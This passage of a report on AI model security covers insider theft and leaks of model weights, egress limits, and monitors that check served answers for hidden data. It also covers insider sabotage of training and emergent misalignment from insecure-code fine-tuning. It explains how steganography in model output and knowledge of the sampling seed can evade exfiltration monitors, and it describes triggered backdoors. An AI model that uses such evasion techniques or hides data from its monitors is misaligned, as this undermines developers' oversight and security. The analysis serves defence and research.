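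The State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry objected that the sanctions harmed the lawful rights of Chinese businesses and that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The State Department's finding is weaker evidence than a verdict because the government did not have to prove it to a jury. Neither the finding nor the trial established that anyone had built a working system from Google's designs.

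All these penalties came long after the loss. Ding received his sentence more than four years after the first upload and almost three years after Google discovered it. The FBI's searches in January 2024 may have stopped the files from spreading further, since agents seized his devices and obtained the contents of both personal accounts, but the searches would not have recovered any copies that investigators didn't know about.

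### Two leaks of actual weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download them. Nobody has publicly identified the source, but it was most likely an approved researcher, because Meta was sending the weights to such researchers and no evidence of a break-in has emerged.

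Meta asked websites to remove copies, but users were sharing the files directly with one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Size was not much of an obstacle either, since the largest model takes up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which a fast home connection can download in a few hours. A limit on data leaving Meta's network would have made no difference, because Meta had sent the files out itself.

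In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before releasing the model. The following month, Meta published the model's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. Meta evidently decided it could accept wide distribution. A company whose income depends on keeping its weights private would have lost much more from the same leak.

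In late January 2024, a user of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, posted an unfamiliar model called "miqu". Other users noticed that it performed and answered much like Mistral's products. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He said it was an old model that Mistral had made by further training Meta's Llama 2, and that the leaked copy was compressed and watermarked.

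A watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a copy came from, may have helped Mistral trace the leak so quickly, though Mensch did not say so. Tracing a copy might deter a customer who fears losing a contract, but it doesn't retrieve the file. Mensch made little attempt to get it back, and suggested on the model's page that the person who posted it might consider crediting Mistral.

In both cases the developer gave recipients the complete file and relied on their agreement, in a licence or a contract, not to pass it on. The more people who hold a file on those terms, the more likely one of them is to break the agreement, and a single breach is enough to make the model public. RAND's SL3 rules would have prevented these leaks by giving outsiders a restricted interface instead of the weights. But that would also have defeated much of Meta's purpose, which was to let researchers study the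 model's internals.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed thefts. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks fit that finding only if "theft" means taking a file that one had no right to hold. The developer loses control of the model whether or not the person who leaked it was allowed to have it.

### Borrowed access to an unreleased model

A partner can also expose a model without having a copy of it. The most prominent recent example is the Mythos Preview incident, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts. Anthropic had limited the model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, but an outside group reportedly got into it through a contractor's access.

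This incident involved no reported loss of weights, so it was easier to contain than the LLaMA and Mistral leaks. A developer can close an account on its own servers but cannot delete a file from thousands of private computers. Even without the weights, the group could use the abilities that the developer was trying to withhold for as long as it could send requests to the restricted model.

Contractors make such restrictions harder to enforce. A developer may vet the organisations on its list carefully and still not know who all their employees and suppliers are. It can reduce the risk by issuing credentials to named people and checking whether their use fits their work. The evidence about this incident is much weaker than the evidence about Ding because it comes from reports that no court has examined, so it would be unwise to draw detailed lessons about which control failed.

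### Why these thefts and leaks came to light

Ding, the LLaMA leaker and the Mistral leaker all drew attention to what they had. Ding presented himself to investors as the head of a company that could reproduce Google's technology, and the other two posted the weights online. Google's monitoring caught one late batch of files, but no published account credits monitoring with discovering the main theft or either leak.

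This skews the public record towards people who were careless or wanted others to see what they had taken. An engineer who copied the same documents as Ding and quietly used them at a new job might never have appeared in it, and neither might a spy who passed a weights file to a government with reason to keep the theft secret. Ding's nineteen months may therefore be a short delay for an insider theft, because thefts that take longer to discover are less likely to be in the record yet.

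There are also too few known cases to show how common such thefts are, or how likely a given employee is to commit one. Google, Meta and Mistral have given confidential material to a great many employees, researchers and customers, most of whom have presumably kept it to themselves. The known cases do show that authorised access is enough to cause a serious loss.

Ding's case gives some reason to doubt that the law will deter a determined insider. Punishment discourages people who expect to be caught. Ding's uploads went unnoticed for so long that he had little reason to expect it, so even a ten-year sentence might not have changed his mind. An early alert or a block on the transfer would probably have mattered more for an employee in his position.

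## Limits on how weights can leave a developer's systems

The files Ding took from Google were too small for their size to slow him down. Model weights are much larger, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting how fast they leave its systems. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting this rate, as one of more than 100 security controls in a package it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

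Anthropic designed its ASL-3 standard, which is distinct from RAND's similarly named SL3, for models that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard covers misuse by customers as well as theft. Anthropic first applied it to Claude Opus 4, explaining in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that the model was this dangerous but could no longer rule it out. The security half of the standard is meant to leave the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

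### Approvals, approved software and outgoing data

Under two-party authorisation, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person to approve the request. Someone who takes over a single account therefore can't reach the weights. The permission expires automatically, so security staff have fewer open sessions to watch. The rule is weaker against the genuine owner of an account. Ding's job required the files he took, so a colleague would probably have approved his access.

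Anthropic's computers also run only programs on an approved list, a method called binary allowlisting, so a malicious program that arrives in an email attachment should not start. The company claims only that allowlisting and its other device security software block less sophisticated attacks. They would not necessarily stop an attacker who had tampered with an approved program. Changes to the most sensitive code need extra reviews and a cryptographic signature that identifies who made them. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

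Egress limits restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold model weights. If traffic rises unusually, security systems can block it. Anthropic describes these limits as more experimental than most of its other security measures, which it says are established practice elsewhere. *Activating ASL3 protections* calls Anthropic's own version "preliminary". Anthropic expected to lower the permitted rate over time until even an attacker who had compromised much of the company would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed.

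Setting the limits helped Anthropic even before they were tight, because the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems. But it did not give the permitted rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. It also said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

### The insiders outside the standard

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, and state-sponsored hackers who attack many targets indiscriminately. It does not cover state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, employees working under a state's influence, or "sophisticated insiders".

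The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. A basic insider has neither. A junior researcher who can request temporary access is therefore a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker who cannot is a basic one. Under ASL-3, Anthropic commits to protecting the weights from basic insiders, who would have to break in. Two-party authorisation also hinders sophisticated insiders, who would only have to misuse their permissions, but Anthropic does not commit to stopping them under the standard.

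Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, shortly before it announced ASL-3. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasoning. The weapons risk it considered requires many people to have an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a technique for bypassing the safeguards than from a theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so in Anthropic's view they add little to the risk. The other risk it considered, an AI system sabotaging the company's research, generally doesn't require a stolen model.

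This argument is reasonable if an employee sells the file to one buyer, but much less convincing if the employee publishes it. Within days of the LLaMA leak, anyone with a fast connection could get a copy, so one insider could supply a model without safeguards to the large numbers of people Anthropic was worried about. RAND, by contrast, includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop.

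### How long the weights take to leave

Under an egress limit, the minimum time to copy the weights out is the size of the file in bits divided by the number of bits that can leave each second.

A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. Transferring it out takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed for a data centre, and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits a second.

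A thief can shorten the transfer time by making the file smaller. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two, which rounds the numbers more coarsely, halves both the file size and the time. The tenth-size copy that RAND warns of would cut both by 90 per cent.

| Copy of the model | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per weight (2 TB) | 27 minutes | 1.9 days | 18.5 days |
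| One byte per weight (1 TB) | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| A tenth of the original (0.2 TB) | 2.7 minutes | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days |

Even the slowest rate here, ten megabits a second, would let about 3.2 terabytes leave in a month, whereas RAND's SL5 standard allows 50 gigabytes. At the SL5 rate, the full file would take 40 months to leave, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

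The limit must also apply to the total leaving by all routes. If a developer caps each of its 10,000 servers at 10 megabits a second, an attacker who controls all of them can send a different ten-thousandth of the file from each, at a combined 100 gigabits a second, and steal the whole model in under three minutes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same number of servers as an example of a theft too fast for people to interrupt. Backups, staff laptops and cloud partners are routes too, as is physical removal. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) points out that weights in a data centre must leave either through its internet connection or physically, for instance on a hard drive.

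Slowing a theft helps only if someone notices it in time. A delay of 18.5 days would be ample for a security team that investigates unusual traffic within a day, but Google took nineteen months to discover Ding's main theft.

### The answers have to go out

A developer that sells access to a model can't set a very low limit on outgoing data, because its customers' answers leave through the same connection that stolen data would. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed capping all the data that leaves the machines serving a model, at a level high enough for normal business but too low for the weights to get out. The limit would hold even if an attacker had full control of those machines. Greenblatt was unsure whether this was feasible. If it wasn't, a thief would still need a substantial share of the outgoing capacity, which might be a serious obstacle.

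The volume of text that developers send to users makes limits on outgoing data less effective. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues roughly estimate in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day. Sending that much requires an average of 93 megabits a second, and more at busy times. An attacker who could use all of that capacity would remove a 2-terabyte model in two days.

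Compressing answers before they leave, and restoring them on the customer's side, would allow a lower limit. Ordinary text is repetitive and compresses well, while weights look much more like random numbers and compress far less. If compression reduced the day's text to a tenth of its size, the developer could lower the limit tenfold, and the same theft would take 20 days.

An attacker may also try to disguise the weights as the model's answers. Weights sent as plain numbers would be easy to recognise. Karvonen proposed in 2024 that a second language model measure how surprising each message is, known as its perplexity, and flag gibberish. But an attacker who controls the serving software can hide data in sensible prose by choosing between words that are almost equally suitable. Rinberg and colleagues warn that this technique, called steganography, can get past a perplexity filter.

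### Checking answers against a trusted copy

One proposed defence is to check whether the model should have produced the answer. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A number called the seed determines the pick. If a developer records the prompt, the answer and the seed, it can rerun the same model on a separate, trusted machine and should get nearly the same text.

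The match is not perfect because chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can produce slightly different totals. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference may change which one the model outputs. Rinberg and colleagues found that this left the next token uncertain at only about 2 per cent of positions.

An attacker can hide data only where the checker would accept more than one token. A choice among *n* acceptable tokens can carry log₂ *n* bits, so a choice between two can carry one bit. With a free choice from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token could carry 17 bits. If the attacker can choose between two tokens at only one position in fifty, the average is 0.02 bits per token.

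This sum is idealised, and a practical check has to tolerate more variation. Rinberg and colleagues tested four openly available models on 500 prompts taken from real conversations. For a model with 30 billion weights, they limited the hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of what the answers could otherwise carry. A theft would therefore take more than 200 times as long, which in their example means over 200 days instead of about one. The 0.5 per cent is an upper limit on what any attacker could send without being flagged, so a real attacker would probably send less.

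The paper is less clear about how often the check wrongly flags honest tokens. It gives the rate as below 0.01 in one place and as 0.01 per cent in another. In a billion honest tokens, a rate of 0.01 would mean ten million false flags, while 0.01 per cent would mean 100,000.

Checking takes modest computation because a checker can process a finished answer in a single pass instead of writing it one token at a time. This is typically three to ten times faster than generating the answer. The checker also needs only a random sample of messages. A service that sends a terabyte a day in messages of two kilobytes sends 500 million messages. If one in a hundred contains hidden data, a sample of 100,000 messages, or 0.02 per cent, will include about 1,000 that do.

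The demands on the rest of the system are heavier. The developer must keep records that nobody can alter, choose the sample unpredictably, and protect the checking machine, which also holds the weights. The method also assumes that the attacker has no other way to take the weights out, such as on a laptop or a stolen drive. An insider who administers the records or the checking machine could defeat the method, so those systems need two-party authorisation as well.

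Rinberg and colleagues scored individual tokens but left open when a developer should raise the alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the simplest rule, raising it at the first token that the earlier method classed as dangerous. The rule failed because it set off an alarm on 98 to 100 per cent of honest streams of 250 answers, and on none of the streams from an attacker who did not know the seed.

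The replacement monitor keeps a running score. The score rises when an answer differs from the trusted copy's answer in a way that rounding rarely explains, and it can fall after other answers. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200 times its starting value. The method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs, provided that the prompts, the model and the serving software stay like those used to calibrate it. Developers change these fairly often and would then have to recalibrate the monitor.

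In tests on four models, the new method raised no false alarms and caught every simulated leak by an attacker without the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to catch. The method detected all, some or none of these attempts within 250 answers, depending on the model and the speed of the leak, and on two of the models it missed nearly all of them.

These misses matter less for weights than for small secrets. The fastest leak that escaped detection in every trial carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking a 2-terabyte model would take about 530 trillion tokens. A service producing a terabyte of text a day, at four bytes per token, would need almost six years to generate that many. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens.

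The same comparison can reveal a tampered model. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) used it to distinguish a model from a copy whose weights were stored at four bits each, almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Anthropic set out to build a prototype to detect tampering. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes the worry that very capable attackers might alter a model after training, and the hope that the company could verify which weights had produced an answer.

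According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company had a prototype running on its production systems by October 2026. While building it, Anthropic also began to cryptographically sign all its internal token traffic so that it could detect changes in transit. The signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault. This is encouraging evidence that the system detects errors, but an attacker trying to stay hidden would be much harder to detect.

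### What developers have promised

Under its current policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, although it may change the specific measures. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, it promises protections that are at least as strong as ASL-3 and cover more kinds of misuse.

The policy also makes recommendations for the whole industry that are more ambitious than these plans. For the same models, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. It recommends that, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, safeguards also hold against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused while others continued,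 the least careful would set the pace.

Anthropic's own plan for insiders relies more on watching them. By 1 January 2027 it aims to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI analyse them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. By 1 July 2027 it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements, which it has not published in full. In May 2026 it postponed part of a trial of extreme security practices from 15 May to 30 September and said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that the trial was broadly complete, though without physical security to match, and that it planned to run models in isolated environments soon.

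The company may change these target dates, but it has made firmer promises about disclosure. It will record and report any departure in practice from the safeguards described in its regular risk reports, and about once a year an outside reviewer will check whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's rewritten policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, since the company promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. The criticism applies more to protections for future models than to the existing ASL-3 controls, which Anthropic has said it will keep whatever its competitors do.

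The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These targets are clearer than Anthropic's because an outsider can look up what each level involves. But Google DeepMind offers them as recommendations for the field, and has noted that one company's precautions are much less effective if others do not take them too.

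OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, does not specify a RAND security level. It sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs security controls such as access restrictions, checks on software suppliers and outside audits. OpenAI had not yet written a security standard for Critical and promised to halt further development until it had one. This promise is unusually strong, but OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

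### What the law requires

Unlike such policies, which companies can rewrite, the European Union's AI Act is legally binding. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing "systemic risk", to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

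The Act does not define "adequate". In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that provides the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused.

Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and the list must include insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. They commit to keeping a register of every place where unreleased weights are stored, encrypting the files, and limiting the number of people who can reach them directly. The code also includes limits on the rate of output from software with access to the weights. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

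To guard against insider threats, signatories of the code agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or the systems that control them. They also agree to train staff to recognise and report insider threats. The code treats models as possible insiders too, and calls for sandboxes to stop them from copying themselves out. It also calls for checking training data for signs of tampering.

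Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3, but they are exactly the people to whom the code's background checks apply. This exclusion does not necessarily contradict the code, because ASL-3 is only part of the company's security programme. But a company could not satisfy the code by planning only for employees without access.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about compliance.

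SB 53 requires a company to disclose its approach and keep to it, but does not set a minimum level of protection. A voluntary promise becomes enforceable once it appears in the legally required framework, which gives companies a reason to word the framework cautiously. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a breach of the policy is not automatically a breach of Californian law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that New York has a similar law on safety frameworks.

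The rules on reporting thefts also differ. Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so a company could lose a model without having to report it under that heading. By the time someone is hurt or killed, a report would come too late to help the authorities trace the file. The EU code is stricter and requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including the exfiltration of its weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for US legislation, would likewise count unauthorised exfiltration as an incident even if no one had yet been harmed.

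The main new federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

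Outside auditors could be valuable for weight security because the public can't see whether an egress limit covers every route or how many exceptions a company allows. Their value will depend on what the January standards require them to examine. A company that missed either date would break its commitment, but the accord itself creates no legal duty to meet the dates.

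## Insiders who changed a training run or a live model

Egress limits don't stop an insider from altering a model. Two companies have publicly blamed insiders for such changes. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, says an intern tampered with training code in 2024. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said in 2025 that someone had changed the standing instructions of its Grok chatbot without permission. No court is known to have ruled on either claim, but a Beijing court has convicted an engineer at another company of destroying that company's models and training data.

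### The accusation against a ByteDance intern

According to ByteDance, a doctoral student interning on its advertising technology team tampered with code in June and July 2024 and disrupted the training of a research model. The company says the intern was unhappy about how the team allocated resources. It dismissed the intern in August and informed the university and two industry bodies. The public learned about this only in October, when posts about it spread on Chinese social media.

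The posts claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. Mo and Goh report that ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated". The company also said that the intern had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models, according to Chen, in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (2024) still gives $10 million in damage as a fact, although the article includes the denial.

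ByteDance's lawsuit is a better guide to the loss. *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (Xu, 2024) reports that Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted the case on 25 November 2024. The company wants a public apology, 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and 20,000 yuan for expenses. According to TechNode, legal experts thought the damages claim was consistent with direct losses such as wasted computing power. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU per hour, $1.1 million pays for 550,000 hours, or about 375 GPUs running throughout June and July. This would be a serious loss for one research project but is far below the rumoured scale. The figure comes from ByteDance, which had reasons to play down the damage in public and to claim as much as possible in court.

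The technical details are less certain. Wu's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) repeats a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern used a vulnerability connected with Hugging Face to put destructive code into models that colleagues shared. Training became unstable and gave disappointing results, but ByteDance's machine-learning engineers could not find the cause. Some of the social media posts also said that the intern attended meetings about the problem and pretended to know nothing. ByteDance's published statements accuse the intern of malicious interference but do not confirm these details.

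The former intern's account is hard to establish. TechNode reports that the intern repeatedly denied any involvement. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that ByteDance sued because the intern refused to acknowledge the gravity of the conduct. That differs from a denial of involvement, since the intern could have admitted the act and disputed only how serious it was. Mo and Goh emailed the former intern but had received no reply when they published. That December, a paper from ByteDance and Peking University won an award at a leading AI conference, and people speculated that its lead author was the person ByteDance was suing. Neither the lead author nor ByteDance answered Jiang's questions for *TikTok owner ByteDance wins outstanding research award at annual 'Olympics of AI'*.

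The court does not appear to have published a verdict. The sabotage therefore remains an allegation, and so does the motive.

### A conviction for deleting models and data

The Beijing conviction rests on firmer evidence. An algorithm engineer surnamed Wang joined a technology company in January 2024 to work on AI-generated short dramas. That September, Wang ran a deletion command on the company's servers to free up space for private work. The command ran for 17 hours and removed 89 terabytes of models and training data, according to 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026).

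Wang said the deletion was an accident. Prosecutors found chat records on Wang's phone showing long-standing use of company resources for outside jobs, as 北京新闻's *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026) reports. They argued from this that the deletion was deliberate. The court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered compensation of about 204,000 yuan. A higher court dismissed an appeal on 26 June 2026.

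This attack on availability was obvious because the company's AI research stopped. Nobody had to prove that the data was missing, but the dispute over intent depended on private messages, which a company's security team would not normally be able to read. If a command that runs for 17 hours sets off an alarm, the company has time to interrupt it. Limits on bulk deletion and a separate backup would protect against both deliberate and accidental deletion.

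### Unauthorised changes to Grok

An insider can also change a model's behaviour without training it. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt of the Grok account that replies to users on the social network X. The edited prompt instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Grok then began raising false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics.

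Users noticed within hours, without special tools, because the replies were public and far off topic. The behaviour lasted "a few hours", 404 Media reports, and xAI published its explanation the next day. An edit that affected only questions about South African politics might have lasted much longer.

xAI already had a review process for changes to the prompt, but said that someone had "circumvented" it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company did not explain how. Its wording suggests that review was a rule for staff to follow and that the software would accept an edit without it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not reveal what had happened to the people responsible.

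The company reversed the edit and promised extra checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. It also set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and began publishing its system prompts on GitHub. Outsiders can spot a suspicious instruction there if the published text matches the prompt in use.

xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had added it without asking. If so, one person was able to change a live product without approval, and the company did not close the gap before it happened again.

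In both cases, nobody outside xAI has verified its claim that the change was unauthorised. A company embarrassed by an instruction its managers had approved would have a motive to blame a rogue employee, but there is no good evidence that xAI did this.

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI changed its instructions again. xAI removed one of the new instructions, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and later attributed the behaviour to a faulty update. It did not blame a rogue employee this time. A second reviewer can stop a colleague from changing the prompt alone, but may approve a harmless-looking sentence without foreseeing its effect. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told reporters that language models do not "precisely understand their system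 prompts". Reviewers therefore need to read the new prompt and test the model with it.

### Why sabotage resembles an ordinary fault

A system prompt is short enough for an engineer to read, compare with the previous version and restore within minutes. A bad training run gives engineers much less evidence of the cause, and runs often go wrong without any tampering. Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) report in *PaLM* that the loss suddenly jumped on about 20 occasions while Google was training its largest PaLM model. The engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data. To test whether the data alone was at fault, they trained a different checkpoint on the same batches, and no jump occurred. The cause seemed to be the combination of those batches with the state of the model at that point.

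Hardware failures can also make sabotage harder to recognize, because an engineer who sees a crash in a large training run has good reason to suspect faulty hardware first. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of one training run, or nearly eight a day. The company traced about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

Results also vary when nothing has gone wrong. Two runs with the same code can start from different random weights, take the data in a different order and round their sums differently. Suppose that a model's final test score normally varies with a standard deviation σ of one point, and that a saboteur lowers the average by δ, also one point. The team wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The number of runs it needs with the suspect code, and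 again with clean code, is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 16.

The team would therefore have to train 32 models. If each takes a week on 8,000 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour, one run costs about $2.7 million and the whole comparison about $86 million. Detecting a three-point drop would require only two runs of each kind.

Engineers can save money by repeating a short stretch of training from a saved checkpoint or by training a smaller model. These tests help only if the fault appears in that stretch or at that size. They also require an exact record of the original run's code, data and settings. Without it, the team may repeat the run with the fault still in place, or remove the fault by accident and never find out what it was.

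Many people can change those ingredients. Researchers may have altered the training code, replaced a data set and upgraded several software libraries between a good run and a bad one, all for legitimate reasons. Signed changes help narrow the search, but a signature cannot show whether someone entered a learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) ten times too high by mistake or as sabotage. To tell the difference, investigators need evidence from outside the training system, such as Wang's messages, or a pattern of changes too consistent to be accidental.

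### How 6,000 examples changed a model

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, showed how far a small set of fine-tuning examples can shift a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, at the time one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. If each example averaged 300 tokens, the set would be about seven megabytes, small enough to email.

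The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humanity, and others contained dangerous advice. Another AI model graded the answers. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, about 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or values, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, which is the better estimate of how often the problem would appear in varied conversation.

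In control experiments, GPT-4o did not give the misaligned answers when the researchers trained it on secure code for similar requests. It gave few, if any, when the training examples kept the insecure code but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, and the context in which the assistant supplied it mattered. Someone who reviewed only the assistant's code could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

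Models trained on 500 different examples, repeated to bring the total to 6,000, were much less misaligned than models trained on 6,000 different ones. Misalignment was also weaker in some other models, and almost absent in the smaller GPT-4o mini.

Other groups have since reproduced the basic result. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights. OpenAI researchers also reproduced the effect that year and found that further training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it.

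More recently, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, confirmed that the misalignment is broad but varies considerably from question to question. They tried different learning schedules for one fine-tuning task, but found no strong run that fit the training examples equally well and was better aligned. A low training loss is therefore no evidence that a fine-tuning job is safe. Zhang and colleagues could also partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers from the model's internal activity before the narrow training, so the damage depends on the starting model as well as the data.

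### What a tampered fine-tuning job could do

These experiments make it plausible that one person with write access to a fine-tuning set could damage a model's behavior well beyond the subject of the altered examples, without writing anything about deception or power. A contractor who carelessly supplied thousands of insecure programs might cause the same harm, so finding such examples in a data set would not prove sabotage.

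But the conditions favoured the effect. Every example in the main training set was flawed, and the model had no further training between the fine-tuning and the test. At a laboratory, an insider's examples would probably be mixed with many good ones, and other teams might continue training the model for weeks afterwards. OpenAI's success in reversing the effect suggests that ordinary later training could weaken it too, though a laboratory could not rely on that.

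The method is also poorly suited to a deliberate attack. An attacker who wanted a model to favour one company or leak one kind of secret would get scattered hostile remarks, which a few hundred routine test questions should expose. At the 6 per cent rate, and if answers were independent, the chance of seeing no misaligned answer in 100 would be 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2 per cent.

A trigger would make such tests much less useful. Betley and colleagues trained a version on examples where the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger. Without the trigger, fewer than one answer in a thousand was misaligned. Finding such behaviour afterwards requires an audit like those tried in later experiments. Outsiders can plant a trigger by poisoning pretraining data, but an insider with access to the fine-tuning set can be much surer that the model will train on the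 poisoned examples.

Unlike the team with the bad pretraining run, a developer that suspects a fine-tuning job can repeat it many times, because fine-tuning on a few thousand examples takes little compute. It can start each run from the same clean checkpoint and train with or without the suspect data. Repeating the runs makes random variation much less of an obstacle, so the developer can find out which examples did the damage even if it never learns who put them there or why.

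## The experiment that poisoned models with 250 documents

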